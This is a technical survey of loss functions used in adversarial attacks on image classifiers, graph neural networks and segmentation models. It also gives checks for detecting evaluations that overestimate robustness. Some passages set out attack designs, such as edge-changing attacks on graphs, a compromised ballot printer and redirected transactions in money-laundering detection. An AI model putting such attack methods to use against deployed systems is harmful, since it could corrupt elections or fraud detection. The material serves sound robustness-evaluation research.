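Ma and colleagues name label smoothing as a major cause. This method trains the model to put less than full confidence in the true class and to spread the rest evenly over the others. They adversarially trained the same network with and without it. Smoothing raised robust accuracy under PGD from 45.32% to 51.15%, but accuracy under their own attack fell slightly, from 44.70% to 44.54%, so the apparent gain of almost six points came entirely from PGD searching less effectively on the smoothed network.

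They also propose a measure of imbalance, using only the pixels where the two terms conflict. It adds up the net slopes separately for the pixels each term dominates, then divides the larger total by the smaller. A high ratio is a reason to look further, but it doesn't measure how much an attack has overestimated robustness. One model had a higher ratio than another but was 11 points more robust under the new attack.

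A defence can also make the loss surface so rough that searches with ordinary settings get stuck. In *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018) trained models to give similar logits to an image and its adversarially altered copy. They reported that accuracy on ImageNet under PGD rose from 1.5% to 27.9%.

In *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, Mosbach and colleagues (2018) found that pairing the logits of unaltered images and penalising large logits both made errors harder for gradient attacks to find without making the model more robust. They exposed the errors by using many random restarts and exhaustively searching PGD's settings. They also found that the original method, adversarial logit pairing, was not drastically better than adversarial training alone.

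### Six checks, in order

An evaluator who suspects that an attack is too weak can use the following checks to narrow down the cause. The early checks take little compute, and their records make the later ones easier to interpret.

1. Record the loss, the margin and the error for each input at every step. A loss that stays at exactly zero suggests rounding. A loss that keeps rising while the margin stalls just above zero suggests that cross-entropy is raising several rivals at once.

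2. Count an input as broken if any step produced an error, even if the last one did not. APGD, in the form Croce and Hein published, returns the point with the highest loss, which may be a correct prediction. In the radius-0.8 example, a search that happens to start at the diagonal error climbs from a loss of 0.920 to 0.970 and ends on a correct prediction.

3. Allow an unlimited change and check that accuracy falls to zero. The attacker can now turn a cat picture into any picture at all, including one that the model confidently calls a dog. A loss above ln K, which guarantees an error, is then within reach, so the highest cross-entropy also belongs to an error. Any accuracy that remains therefore points to the search.

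4. Swap the loss and keep the starting points, step sizes and number of steps the same. If the new loss finds additional errors, compute the old loss at each of them, in double precision or higher, and compare it with the old attack's final value.

5. Swap the search and keep the loss the same, for example by adding restarts, changing the step size or replacing PGD with APGD. If accuracy falls, the old search was missing errors that its own objective could find.

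6. Add a gradient-free attack, such as the Square Attack in AutoAttack. If it breaks inputs that survived the gradient attacks, the gradients are probably misleading. If it breaks none, that proves little, because it is usually the weaker attack.

The third check is worth repeating at several budgets. Accuracy should never rise with epsilon, because every change allowed at a small epsilon is also allowed at a larger one. When Mahmood and colleagues used APGD with cross-entropy on one of their ballot classifiers, accuracy was 0% at 64/255 but 45.3% at 255/255, so the attack at 255/255 missed errors that were within its budget. Passing the check is weaker evidence than failing it, since a search that succeeds with unlimited changes may still fail at 8/255.

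Croce and Hein showed experimentally why the fourth and fifth checks must be combined with the comparison of losses. They ran three losses with two searches on 43 models and reported the average robust accuracy.

| Search | Cross-entropy | Margin loss | DLR |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD with momentum | 54.84% | 50.42% | 50.47% |
| APGD | 54.00% | 49.46% | 48.53% |

Replacing cross-entropy lowered the average by 4.4 to 5.5 points, while replacing the search lowered it by 0.8 to 1.9. But some of the 43 models have masked gradients, and when gradients vanish, a new loss repairs the search. The averages can't separate this effect from that of a better objective, so they don't establish that cross-entropy's main fault is a wrong objective.

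The next table lists common symptoms. The last row covers defences like the one with dummy classes, where the attack meets its objective without causing the whole system to make an error.

| Symptom | Likely cause | Deciding test |
|---|---|---|
| Loss and gradient are zero from the first step | Logits too large for the number format | Divide the logits by their gap, or use the margin loss |
| Accuracy stays above zero with unlimited changes | Failed search | Start from an image of another class and check that the loss is higher there |
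| Accuracy rises as epsilon grows | Failed search | Start the larger attack from the errors of the smaller one |
| Loss rises while the margin stalls just above zero | Wrong objective, with several strong rivals | Find an error with the margin loss and check whether its cross-entropy is lower |
| Errors appear during the run and later vanish | Wrong objective, or steps that are too large | Compare the loss at the lost error with the final loss |
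| Restarts or new step sizes lower accuracy sharply | Rough loss surface | Keep the loss and try many search settings |
| Raising one rival's logit works better than the margin loss | Imbalanced gradients | Attack the terms separately, then the full margin |
| A gradient-free attack beats the gradient attacks | Missing or misleading gradients | Run both with the same loss and compare the values they reach |
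| The margin is negative but the system's answer is right | Objective aimed at the wrong outcome | Rewrite the loss to match the system's final answer |

### A ballot classifier that did not reach zero

*Analyzing Physical Adversarial Example Threats to Machine Learning in Election Systems* (Kamal, Eada and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the need for the third check. It considers an attacker who compromises a ballot printer and adds faint noise to blank bubbles so that a scanner reads them as votes. In this setting, an evaluation that misses even a small share of errors can matter. Mahmood and colleagues give the example of a race with a two-point margin in which 12% of voters choose neither candidate. If every ballot carries the noise and it fools the classifier 10% of the time, the trailing candidate can win by half a point.

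Kamal and colleagues ran APGD with cross-entropy on 1,000 images, half of them blank bubbles and half filled, and let it change every pixel across its full range. Five of the six models they list fell to 0% accuracy. The sixth, CaiT, an image transformer trained on both ambiguous and clear marks, stayed at 1.7% (17 images) even after extensive tuning. They then switched to what they call a modified DLR loss, which drops the usual denominator because it needs a third class. This leaves the ordinary margin loss, which brought CaiT's accuracy to zero.

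This was a failed search, although the change of loss might suggest a wrong objective. With two classes, the image with the highest cross-entropy also has the lowest margin. When every image is allowed, the model misclassifies that image.

In exact arithmetic, with the same start and settings, APGD should visit the same images with either loss. With two classes, the cross-entropy gradient is the margin-loss gradient multiplied by 1 − p, where p is the true class's probability. That factor is positive, so the two gradients have the same signs. APGD also compares loss values to decide when to shorten its steps, and both losses rank any two images in the same order. A difference in the results must therefore come from rounding or from a difference in settings.

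Mahmood and colleagues' earlier results on similar models fit this account. On their linear classifiers, the two losses gave identical accuracies at every epsilon. But on the ResNet-20 whose gradients were zero at the first step, accuracy was 100% under cross-entropy and 0% under the margin loss when the attack could use the full pixel range. Accuracy on their own CaiT models fell to zero with both losses, so the architecture alone does not cause the problem.

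Rounding could have stopped the search on the 17 images even if their gradients had not vanished completely. In single precision, the stored cross-entropy is typically zero once the margin exceeds about 17, while part of the gradient can remain nonzero up to a margin of about 103. Between those values, APGD may move in a useful direction but record no improvement. It then halves its step size and returns to the best point so far, which is still the starting image.

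Kamal and colleagues do not report the logits or gradients of the surviving images, or the exact settings of the cross-entropy run, so poor step sizes remain a possible cause. Running both losses in double precision from the same start, with identical settings, would show whether rounding was the cause.

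## Dividing one budget among many predictions: attacks on graphs

Unlike the image attackers above, an attacker on a graph usually has one budget shared across all the predictions. The loss therefore determines which predictions the attacker targets, as well as how it attacks them.

A graph is a set of nodes joined by edges, such as scientific papers joined by citations. In node classification, a model predicts a class for every node, such as each paper's subject. A graph neural network does this by combining a node's own features (for a paper, the words in it) with those of its neighbours. One layer brings in the direct neighbours, and a second adds their neighbours. The graph convolutional network (GCN), a common type, takes a weighted average at each layer. Adding a false citation or deleting a real one can therefore change a paper's predicted subject even if its words stay the same.

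*Robustness of Graph Neural Networks at Scale* (Geisler, Schmidt and colleagues, 2021) studies an attacker who knows the trained model and may add or delete a fixed number of edges. A local attack targets a single node, and raising that node's cross-entropy often works well enough, as it does for an image. In a global attack, the attacker tries to cause as many errors as possible across the graph, usually by raising the mean cross-entropy over all nodes.

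In global attacks on large graphs, Geisler and colleagues often saw this loss rise while accuracy did not fall. They studied this most closely in a one-layer GCN on directed graphs, where each changed edge affects only one node's prediction. With a budget of 1% of the edges, accuracy in some runs dropped during the first steps and then recovered almost to its original level, although the loss rose throughout. This pattern is consistent with the attack moving changes from nodes it had flipped to nodes that were misclassified from the start. The effect was weaker on undirected graphs and in deeper networks, where one change affects several nodes.

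### Why cross-entropy keeps attacking wrong nodes

A gradient attack scores each possible edge change by how fast the total loss would rise. By the chain rule, each node's contribution to that score is the edge's effect on the node's logits multiplied by the gradient of the loss with respect to those logits.

The derivative of the cross-entropy, ln(sum of eᶻ over all logits z) − T, with respect to the true class's logit T is p − 1, where p is the true class's probability. The weight therefore has size 1 − p, as it does for images.

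Cross-entropy weights the gradient through a prediction's true logit by 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives the true class. This weight hardly matters when PGD attacks a single image with a limit on each pixel, because PGD then uses only the signs of the gradient. When an attack divides one budget among many nodes, the weight affects which nodes it targets. The weight is 0.98 for a node with p = 0.02, 0.45 for one with p = 0.55, and 0.02 for one with p = 0.98. If one edge change could lower the true logit of any one of these nodes by the same amount, the attack would target the first node, which the model already misclassifies. That change lowers the node's p further and raises its weight, so the attack is even more likely to target it again.

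Geisler and colleagues saw this pattern on PubMed, a citation graph of 19,717 papers. With a budget of 1% of the edges, the cross-entropy attack on a one-layer GCN used much of its budget on nodes that were already misclassified. On Citeseer, a smaller citation graph, one such attack concentrated on nodes where the model assigned nearly all the probability to a wrong class.

The Carlini-Wagner loss has the opposite fault. In work on graphs, the name usually means the margin loss capped at zero, which stops rising once a node is misclassified. It gives every correctly classified node a weight of 1 and every misclassified node a weight of 0. A node that the model barely gets right therefore counts as much as one it classifies confidently, and the attack changes whichever edges move the logits most. Geisler and colleagues found that it spread its changes over correctly classified nodes roughly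 in proportion to the number at each confidence level. In the worst case, it uses the whole budget on confident nodes without flipping any of them.

### Seven edges for six nodes

Suppose a model classifies six nodes correctly, and flipping their predictions takes 1, 1, 2, 3, 5 and 8 edge changes, respectively. The attacker can make seven changes, and each change affects at most one node.

| How the attacker spends seven changes | New errors |
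|---|---|
| Cheapest nodes first: 1 + 1 + 2 + 3 | 4 |
| The node that costs 5, then both nodes that cost 1 | 3 |
| The nodes that cost 5 and 2 | 2 |
| All seven on the node that costs 8 | 0 |
| All seven on nodes that are already wrong | 0 |

As in the earlier example with ten inputs, the last plan can still raise the mean cross-entropy the most.

A real attacker does not know in advance how many changes it would take to misclassify each node, and finding out would require a separate attack on every node. The margin is a substitute that takes little compute, since a node near the decision boundary should need fewer changes.

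### When the cheapest-first plan is optimal

Geisler and colleagues turn this idea into two requirements for a loss. They measure the margin in probabilities instead of logits. Their margin, ψ, is the true class's probability minus the highest other probability, so it lies between −1 and 1. Their Definition 1 asks for the following:

- Property I: the derivative of the loss with respect to T is zero when ψ is negative, so the attacker gains nothing by pushing a node that is already wrong.
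- Property II: for any two correct nodes, the derivative is lower for the one with the smaller margin. The attacker raises the loss by lowering T, which makes these derivatives negative, so a lower value means a stronger pull.

Cross-entropy violates the first property and the Carlini-Wagner loss violates the second.

Their Proposition 1 describes an attacker who takes nodes in order of this derivative, most negative first, until the budget runs out. If the loss has both properties, this attacker causes as many errors as the budget allows, under two assumptions:

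- Assumption 1: the attacked nodes are independent, because the parts of the graph that their predictions depend on do not overlap.
- Assumption 2: the number of changes needed to flip a node depends only on the size of its margin, and grows with it.

If an optimal plan flips node w but skips a node q with a smaller margin, the proof replaces w with q. Flipping q uses no more of the budget than flipping w (Assumption 2), and the swap leaves every other node as it was (Assumption 1). The new plan therefore flips just as many nodes within the same budget. Repeating the swap eventually gives the plan that takes the smallest margins first, which in the example is 1 + 1 + 2 + 3.

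The proposition assumes that the attacker chooses whole nodes, whereas a gradient attack usually chooses one edge at a time. Property II reduces this difference. If a node needs three changes, the first one shrinks its margin and increases its gradient, so the attack is more likely to make the other two.

### How realistic are the assumptions?

Geisler and colleagues defend Assumption 1 for large graphs and small budgets, where two attacked nodes are unlikely to be close together. A rough calculation for PubMed, where papers have 4.5 links each on average, suggests how small the budget has to be. In a two-layer GCN, a changed edge affects at least the predictions of its two endpoints and their direct neighbours, or about 11 nodes. Changing 1% of the edges can therefore shift up to a quarter of all predictions, though most of them only slightly. At 10%, an average node has about 2.5 changes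 close enough to affect its prediction, so the nodes are no longer close to independent.

Starting with the nodes that take the fewest edge changes to flip can be the wrong plan when the same changes can flip several nodes. Suppose an attacker can change two edges. Two separate nodes take one change each, so this plan causes two errors. Elsewhere in the graph, three neighbouring nodes take two changes each, but the same two changes flip all three, so attacking them instead causes three errors.

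In *Towards More Practical Adversarial Attacks on Graph Neural Networks*, Ma, Ding and Mei (2020) added the same small noise vector to the features of a few nodes, which they selected by a random-walk score of influence on other nodes. As the noise grew stronger, the loss kept rising almost linearly, but the error rate stopped rising. They argue that with strong noise, one attacked node can often change a neighbour's predicted class by itself, so attacking more nodes in the same area adds few errors. They therefore corrected the score with a greedy procedure that allows for these diminishing returns.

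Their choice of loss probably contributed to the gap. They define the loss as the highest logit minus the true class's logit, which is zero for every correctly classified node. Once the number of errors stops growing, any further rise in the loss must therefore come from nodes that are already misclassified. Geisler and colleagues call this finding largely unrelated to their own, because it concerns stronger feature changes on a fixed set of nodes rather than the division of an edge budget. The attacks differ, but in both cases the total loss can keep growing on nodes that are already misclassified.

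Another response to overlap is to make the error rate the objective. *Adversarial Attack on Graph Neural Networks as An Influence Maximization Problem* (2021) links the attack to influence maximisation, the problem of choosing a few people in a network so that their influence spreads as far as possible. Under assumptions about the probability distributions involved, it derives attacks that maximise the expected error rate.

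Assumption 2 is closer to true for the nodes that a small budget is spent on. For a two-layer GCN on Cora ML, a citation graph of 2,810 papers, Geisler and colleagues found that a single change was always enough to flip a node among the 22.9% with the smallest margins. If the budget covers only these nodes, the attacker can target them in any order and cause the same number of errors. For the other nodes, they show that the assumption only has to hold on average for the plan to maximise the expected number of errors, provided that the attacker keeps changing edges around each chosen node until it is misclassified.

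The number of neighbours also affects how much of the budget an attacker needs to misclassify a node. If a model averages a paper's neighbours equally, one false citation makes up a third of the average for a paper with two real links, but less than 1% for a paper with 100. Two papers with the same margin can therefore require very different shares of the budget. For attacks on node features, *A Separation Principle for Adversarial Attacks and Defense of Graph Neural Networks* (2026) derives an optimal attack that changes each node in proportion to the square root of its degree (its number of links, plus one for the node itself). A gradient attack partly accounts for degree even if the loss ignores it, because an edge's score includes its effect on the logits.

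### Masked cross-entropy and the tanh margin

Geisler and colleagues propose two losses. Masked cross-entropy is the ordinary cross-entropy averaged only over V⁺, the set of nodes that the model currently gets right:

masked cross-entropy = (1/|V⁺|) · Σ −ln pᵢ, summed over the nodes i in V⁺.

The tanh margin passes the margin loss through the hyperbolic tangent, an S-shaped curve that runs from −1 to 1:

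tanh margin = tanh(S − T), where S is the highest logit among the wrong classes.

The next table shows the weight each loss gives the true class's logit in a two-class problem, leaving out the constant factor from averaging. The margin here is T − S.

| Margin | p | Cross-entropy | Carlini-Wagner | Masked cross-entropy | tanh margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.982 | 0.018 | 1 | 0.018 | 0.001 |
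| 2 | 0.881 | 0.119 | 1 | 0.119 | 0.071 |
| 0.2 | 0.550 | 0.450 | 1 | 0.450 | 0.961 |
| −0.2 | 0.450 | 0.550 | 0 | 0 | 0.961 |
| −2 | 0.119 | 0.881 | 0 | 0 | 0.071 |
| −4 | 0.018 | 0.982 | 0 | 0 | 0.001 |

With two classes, masked cross-entropy has both properties in Definition 1. With more classes, it can violate Property II because the weight it gives a node depends on p and not on the margin. A node with probabilities of 0.30 for the true class and 0.20, 0.20, 0.20 and 0.10 for the others has a margin of 0.10 and a weight of 0.70. A node with 0.50 for the true class and 0.45 for its strongest rival is closer to the boundary, with a margin of 0.05, but its weight is 0.50.

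Masking worked very well in a greedy attack, which makes the single edge change with the largest gradient, recomputes the gradients and repeats. Geisler and colleagues report that the accuracy of a GCN on PubMed fell twice as much with masked cross-entropy as with ordinary cross-entropy. Elsewhere they report a gain of more than 200%, which taken literally would mean that accuracy fell more than three times as much. Their appendix gives exact figures for a GCN on Cora ML, where the model classified 82.7% of the test nodes correctly before the attack.

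| Loss | Greedy, 1% of edges | Greedy, 10% of edges | PGD, 1% of edges | PGD, 10% of edges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 81.4% | 73.6% | 81.5% | 72.0% |
| Margin loss, no cap | 81.3% | 69.6% | 81.6% | 73.3% |
| Carlini-Wagner | 81.4% | 70.9% | 81.8% | 75.1% |
| Masked cross-entropy | 79.5% | 64.1% | 80.8% | 73.6% |
| tanh margin | 80.1% | 65.3% | 79.7% | 66.2% |

In the greedy attack, masking increased the drop in accuracy from 9.1 to 18.6 points with a budget of 10% of the edges, and from 1.3 to 3.2 points with a budget of 1%. The 3.2-point drop may be close to the limit for independent nodes. If each undirected edge counts once, 1% of the edges is about 80 changes, and 3.2% of the 2,530 test nodes is 81 errors, or about one per change. Ordinary cross-entropy caused about 33 errors with the same budget.

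### Why masking hardly helped PGD

Masked cross-entropy barely improved PGD. With a budget of 10% of the edges, it even made the attack weaker, leaving accuracy 1.6 points higher than ordinary cross-entropy did. Geisler and colleagues attribute this to how PGD handles edges.

1. Give every possible edge change a strength between 0 and 1, starting at or near 0. A strength of 0.3 adds or removes three tenths of an edge.
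2. Raise each strength in proportion to its gradient.
3. If the strengths add up to more than the budget, subtract the same amount from all of them, keeping each between 0 and 1, until the total fits. Return to step 2.
4. After the last step, turn the strengths into whole edge changes, either by keeping the largest or by drawing at random with the strengths as probabilities.

Suppose a model misclassifies a node when the strength of a certain false edge exceeds 0.60. While the node is still classified correctly, each gradient step adds 0.10 to the strength and the budget correction subtracts 0.05. From 0.58, the strength rises to 0.63, and the model misclassifies the node. Masked cross-entropy then gives the node no weight, so the gradient adds nothing, but the correction still subtracts 0.05 because other edges are gaining strength. The strength falls back to 0.58, and the model classifies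 the node correctly again. This cycle can repeat until the attack ends, possibly on a step where the node is classified correctly.

The Carlini-Wagner loss has the same weakness because it also gives misclassified nodes no weight. In one of Geisler and colleagues' runs, accuracy under this loss oscillated around 70% after about 25 steps. The greedy attack avoids the problem because it makes whole changes and rarely reverses them.

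The tanh margin still gives a node a weight of 0.96 just after it flips, at a margin of −0.2, so the false edge keeps gaining strength and the node moves a safe distance past the boundary. The weight then shrinks to 0.07 at a margin of −2, which frees the budget for other nodes. With this loss, PGD lowered accuracy on Cora ML by 16.5 points on a budget of 10% of the edges, compared with 10.7 points with cross-entropy.

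For attacks like PGD, the paper replaces its first definition with Definition 2, which requires the loss to level off as a node becomes confidently wrong and to have a larger gradient for nodes nearer the boundary, on either side of it. This relaxes Property I, because some of the budget now goes to moving nodes that are already wrong a safe distance past the boundary. The greedy attack does not need this safety distance, and on Cora ML it did slightly better with masked cross-entropy than with the tanh margin (64.1% accuracy against 65.3%).

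Masked cross-entropy is also a poor guide for choosing among the graphs that an attack produces, because it can fall when the attacker gains an error. Suppose two nodes are classified correctly with probabilities of 0.55 and 0.90, which gives a loss of 0.35. If the first probability falls to 0.45 in a two-class problem, that node is misclassified and no longer counts toward the average, so the loss drops to 0.11. An evaluator who uses this loss should keep the graph with the most errors rather than the one with the highest loss.

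In their main experiments, Geisler and colleagues used masked cross-entropy for greedy attacks and the tanh margin for the other attacks. PubMed has about 389 million possible links, counting both directions, so the large-scale versions of both attacks examine only a random sample of them at a time. The GCN had 78.1% accuracy before the attacks.

| Attack on PubMed | 5% of edges | 10% of edges |
|---|---|---|
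| Random links between classes, random cuts within them | 76.6% | 75.1% |
| Greedy, masked cross-entropy | 66.1% | 59.2% |
| PGD-style, tanh margin | 68.6% | 62.0% |

The tanh margin's advantage did not carry over to every model. Geisler and colleagues took the graphs that had fooled the plain GCN and gave them to seven other models. With PGD and a budget of 10% of the edges, cross-entropy was stronger than the tanh margin on three of them, by 0.7 to 1.3 points. All three resist attack by giving less weight to unusual neighbours. An attack designed on one model uses that model's margins, and a node that model barely misclassifies may be classified correctly by another. Cross-entropy pushes nodes further past the boundary, which could explain why more of its errors survived the transfer. An evaluation of a defended model should therefore attack that model directly if possible. The differences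 between losses also shrink as the budget grows.

### Weights that favour uncertain nodes

Two papers from 2023 address the same waste in poisoning attacks, in which the attacker changes the graph before the victim trains its model. The attacker trains a stand-in model and uses its gradients to choose which edges to change.

In *Towards Reasonable Budget Allocation in Untargeted Graph Structure Attacks via Gradient Debias*, Liu, Luo and colleagues (2023) derive the bias from the probability p instead of the logit. The derivative of ln p is 1/p, so a node with p = 0.1 gets a weight of 10, four times that of a node with p = 0.4. This agrees with the earlier result, because p changes with the true logit at a rate of p(1 − p), and multiplying that rate by 1/p gives 1 − p.

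Liu and colleagues multiply each node's loss by p, treated as a constant, which cancels the 1/p in the gradient. The attack then lowers the sum of the probabilities p. They describe the resulting gradients as unweighted, which is true only with respect to p. With respect to the true class's logit, the weight is p(1 − p), which is highest at p = 0.5 and close to zero for nodes that are clearly right or wrong. In their measurements, too, the gradients are largest at middling confidence.

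The table compares their complete attack with Meta-Self, the strongest earlier attack in most of their tests. It gives the accuracy of GCNs trained on graphs with 5% of the edges changed. Polblogs is a network of political blogs with two classes, and the other graphs are citation networks.

| Graph | No attack | Meta-Self | Debiased attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 81.7% | 75.8% | 71.4% |
| Cora ML | 84.0% | 76.2% | 75.0% |
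| Citeseer | 69.9% | 60.4% | 55.8% |
| Polblogs | 95.4% | 75.8% | 69.5% |

The debiased attack was weaker in one case, against another type of network, GraphSAGE, trained on Polblogs (66.0% versus 64.1%). The comparison is between whole attacks, so it does not show how much of the gain comes from the objective.

*Cost Aware Untargeted Poisoning Attack against Graph Neural Networks* (Han, Lai and colleagues, 2023) comes closer to isolating the effect of the loss, since it keeps Meta-Self and changes only how the nodes are weighted. It multiplies each node's loss by α · exp(−β · margin²), where the margin is in logits and the constants differ between correctly and incorrectly classified nodes. On Cora, the factor for a correctly classified node is 3.50 at a margin of 0.5 and 0.08 at a margin of 2. For a misclassified node at a margin of −0.5, it is 0.78. The next table again gives accuracy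 with 5% of the edges changed.

| Graph | No attack | Cross-entropy | Weighted cross-entropy | Carlini-Wagner | Weighted Carlini-Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 84.61% | 76.56% | 66.98% | 72.75% | 69.69% |
| Citeseer | 73.95% | 71.49% | 62.58% | 64.37% | 60.79% |
| Polblogs | 95.34% | 77.22% | 76.58% | 83.71% | 83.24% |

Weighting cross-entropy by the margin lowered accuracy by about nine points more than unweighted cross-entropy did on both citation graphs, but by less than one point more on Polblogs. With 10% of the edges changed, weighting made the Carlini-Wagner attack on Citeseer slightly weaker, leaving accuracy at 53.28% rather than 52.17%. Han and colleagues chose the weighting constants by searching for the strongest cross-entropy attack, then reused them for the Carlini-Wagner loss. This tuning may explain part of the gain with cross-entropy and why the gain with the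 Carlini-Wagner loss was smaller.

They also tested a more elaborate way to estimate how many edge changes it takes to misclassify each node. An earlier method by Wang and colleagues weights nodes by the number of edge changes that each can provably withstand. On Cora, with cross-entropy, computing those numbers lengthened the attack from under two minutes to more than 23 hours, yet accuracy fell only to 75.79%. Using the margin took less computation and lowered accuracy further. The number of changes a node can provably withstand may be far below the number needed to misclassify it, which may be why the method helped so little.

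### Nodes with several labels

The tanh margin assumes that each node has one true class. In financial networks, an account can have several labels at once, for example "receives money from many accounts" and "lies on a cycle of five transfers". For such nodes, *Towards Adversarially Robust Multigraph Neural Networks for Financial Crime Analysis* introduces a sigmoid loss. The model gives each label a logit z, which is positive if it predicts that the label applies. Let s be 1 if the label really applies and −1 if it does not. The attacker then lowers the average of

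σ(s · z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−s·z))

over all nodes and labels. Each term is the probability that the model gives to the right answer for one label. Its slope is steepest at z = 0 and close to zero for answers that are clearly right or clearly wrong, so the attack concentrates on uncertain labels.

This is the debiased objective of Liu and colleagues applied to each label separately. In a two-class problem, it is also the tanh margin in another form, because tanh(x) = 2σ(2x) − 1. All three losses then follow the same S-shaped curve, but the tanh margin is twice as steep in the logits.

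The paper tests the sigmoid loss on artificial networks with 8,192 accounts, about 49,000 transactions and 11 labels per account. The attacker may redirect up to 10% of the transactions to other recipients. The success metric is PR-AUC, the area under the precision–recall curve, which is high if the model ranks accounts with a label above those without it. The attack lowered PR-AUC, averaged over the labels, from 99% to 80%. For cycles of five and six transfers, PR-AUC fell from near-perfect to below 60%. Redirecting transactions at random lowered PR-AUC less for almost every label. Models trained on attacked graphs kept an average PR-AUC of about 88%.

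The experiment shows that choosing transactions by gradient works better than choosing them at random, but it tests no other loss, so it doesn't measure how much the sigmoid loss contributes. The objective also fits the metric imperfectly, because PR-AUC depends on the order of the scores. Moving a score from just above zero to just below doesn't change PR-AUC unless the score passes another account's. The attack partly corrects for this at the end by drawing 25 complete graphs from its edge strengths and keeping the one with the lowest PR-AUC.

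The same paper uses the older losses on more realistic money-laundering data, where each transaction is either legal or illegal. In one test, the attacker used the tanh margin and could redirect only illegal transactions, and only among criminal accounts. Redirecting half of the illegal transactions reduced PR-AUC by up to a fifth. In a looser test, the attacker could redirect any transaction and used cross-entropy over all transactions as the objective. Redirecting 10% reduced PR-AUC by 39% to 70%, but random redirection alone reduced it by 19% to 64%, and came within six points of the optimised attack on the two larger data sets. Only about one transaction in 1,000 or 2,000 is illegal in these data, so nearly all the terms in that objective concern legal transactions. Repeating the looser test with the tanh margin would show whether cross-entropy wasted part of the budget.

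## Dividing one budget in segmentation, multi-label and distributional attacks

An attacker who gives up on one node of a graph can use the saved edge changes elsewhere. Giving up on one prediction saves nothing when the attacker alters a single image to cause errors in many predictions, because epsilon limits each pixel value separately and every value can move the full distance whichever predictions are targeted. The attacker instead has to trade predictions off when choosing the direction of each move, since brightening a pixel may push one prediction towards an error and another away from one.

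When changing a pixel makes some predictions worse and others better, the loss determines which direction PGD takes. Suppose one pixel value affects three two-class predictions. One is already wrong, with a probability of 0.02 for its true class, and two are correct, with 0.9 each. Raising the value lowers the margin of the wrong prediction and raises the margins of the correct ones, all at the same rate. Cross-entropy weights the wrong prediction by 0.98 and the correct ones by 0.1 each, so the total loss rises at a rate of 0.98 − 0.2 = 0.78, and PGD raises the value. Lowering it would have moved the two correct predictions closer to being wrong. The weights help determine the signs of the gradient when PGD attacks many predictions at once, but they hardly matter when it attacks only one.

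### Half a million predictions from one image

A semantic segmentation model assigns a class, such as road, car or pedestrian, to every pixel of an image. It makes 524,288 predictions for a street scene of 1,024 by 512 pixels. The standard attack raises the average cross-entropy of these predictions.

Gu, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *SegPGD*, tracked this loss separately for right and wrong pixels and found that the wrong ones supplied most of it during an attack. Their remedy is to change the weights as the attack proceeds. At step t of T, SegPGD raises

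(1 − λ) · (loss on right pixels) + λ · (loss on wrong pixels), with λ = (t − 1) / 2T.

In a 100-step attack, correctly classified pixels have a weight of 1 at the first step and misclassified pixels have a weight of 0. The weights are 0.75 and 0.25 at step 51, and almost equal at the end.

Misclassified pixels need some weight in the loss because otherwise they can become correctly classified again, as nodes do when PGD attacks a graph using masked cross-entropy. Gu and colleagues found that ignoring these pixels throughout, or giving them a small fixed weight, worked less well than the schedule. Their step size of 0.01 was a third of the budget, which probably made such reversals more common.

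### Losses that let go of wrong pixels

*Towards Reliable Evaluation and Fast Training of Robust Semantic Segmentation Models* (Croce, Singh and Hein, 2023) proposed three losses for this task. As before, p is the probability of a pixel's true class.

- Masked cross-entropy counts only the pixels the model gets right, as it does with nodes on a graph.
- Balanced masked cross-entropy also divides each pixel's loss by the number of pixels of its true class in the training images.
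- The Jensen–Shannon divergence measures how far the predicted probabilities are from the correct output. It works out to ln 2 + ½[p ln p − (1 + p) ln(1 + p)], which never exceeds ln 2.

A newer proposal, from Matyasko, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *TsallisPGD*, is a family of losses with an adjustable parameter q:

Tsallis loss = (1 − p^(1−q)) / (1 − q).

As q approaches 1, this loss becomes ordinary cross-entropy. The loss's weight on the true class's logit is p^(1−q) · (1 − p), which peaks at p = (1 − q)/(2 − q), so the attacker can choose which pixels to favour by setting q. With q = 0, the peak is at 0.5 and the weights match those of Liu and colleagues' debiased graph attack. With q = −2, the peak moves to 0.75.

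The next table gives the size of each loss's weight on the true logit in a two-class problem, where pixels with p below 0.5 are misclassified. Only comparisons within a column matter, because the overall size of the gradient doesn't affect PGD's steps.

| p | Cross-entropy | Masked cross-entropy | Jensen–Shannon | Tsallis, q = 0 | Tsallis, q = −2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.034 | 0.090 | 0.073 |
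| 0.6 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.118 | 0.240 | 0.086 |
| 0.4 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.150 | 0.240 | 0.038 |
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 0 | 0.108 | 0.090 | 0.001 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0 | 0.023 | 0.010 | 0.000 |

The Jensen–Shannon divergence gives the most weight to pixels at about p = 0.32, which are slightly wrong, and gradually less as a pixel becomes confidently wrong. This keeps new errors from reverting without a sudden jump in weight at the boundary. The drawback is that a pixel at p = 0.1 still has three times the weight of one at p = 0.9.

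A universal perturbation is one fixed change added to every image, so the pixels of all the images compete for the same budget. Croce and colleagues mention an earlier paper on such attacks that also used a mask. Its targeted attack ignored a pixel only once the model assigned it to the target class with confidence above a set threshold. Like the tanh margin on graphs, this threshold makes the attack push each prediction a safe distance past the boundary before turning to others.

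### Pixel accuracy and intersection over union

Pixel accuracy counts every pixel equally, so large regions such as road and sky dominate it. The more common metric is the mean intersection over union (mIoU). For one class, the intersection over union (IoU) is the number of pixels the model correctly assigns to the class, divided by the number that belong to the class or are assigned to it by the model. The mIoU is the average IoU over classes.

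Suppose a scene has 900 road pixels and 100 pedestrian pixels, and an attacker can flip 90 of them.

| Attack | Pixel accuracy | Road IoU | Pedestrian IoU | mIoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 road pixels become pedestrian | 91% | 90% | 53% | 71% |
| 90 pedestrian pixels become road | 91% | 91% | 10% | 50% |

The two attacks are equally good by pixel accuracy, but the second is much better by mIoU.

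Evaluators usually compute mIoU from pixel counts pooled over the whole test set, so an attacker working on one image cannot optimise it directly. Croce and colleagues instead use an upper bound on mIoU, the average accuracy over classes. The bound holds because the IoU of a class has the same numerator as the share of its pixels that the model gets right, and an equal or larger denominator. In the average, each correct pixel counts in inverse proportion to the size of its class, which gives the weights of the balanced loss.

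This bound helps the attacker, unlike the one that links cross-entropy to the error rate, because pushing average class accuracy towards zero also forces the mIoU down. However, the bound does not account for false positives. In the first attack above, the mIoU is only 71%, although average class accuracy is still 95%.

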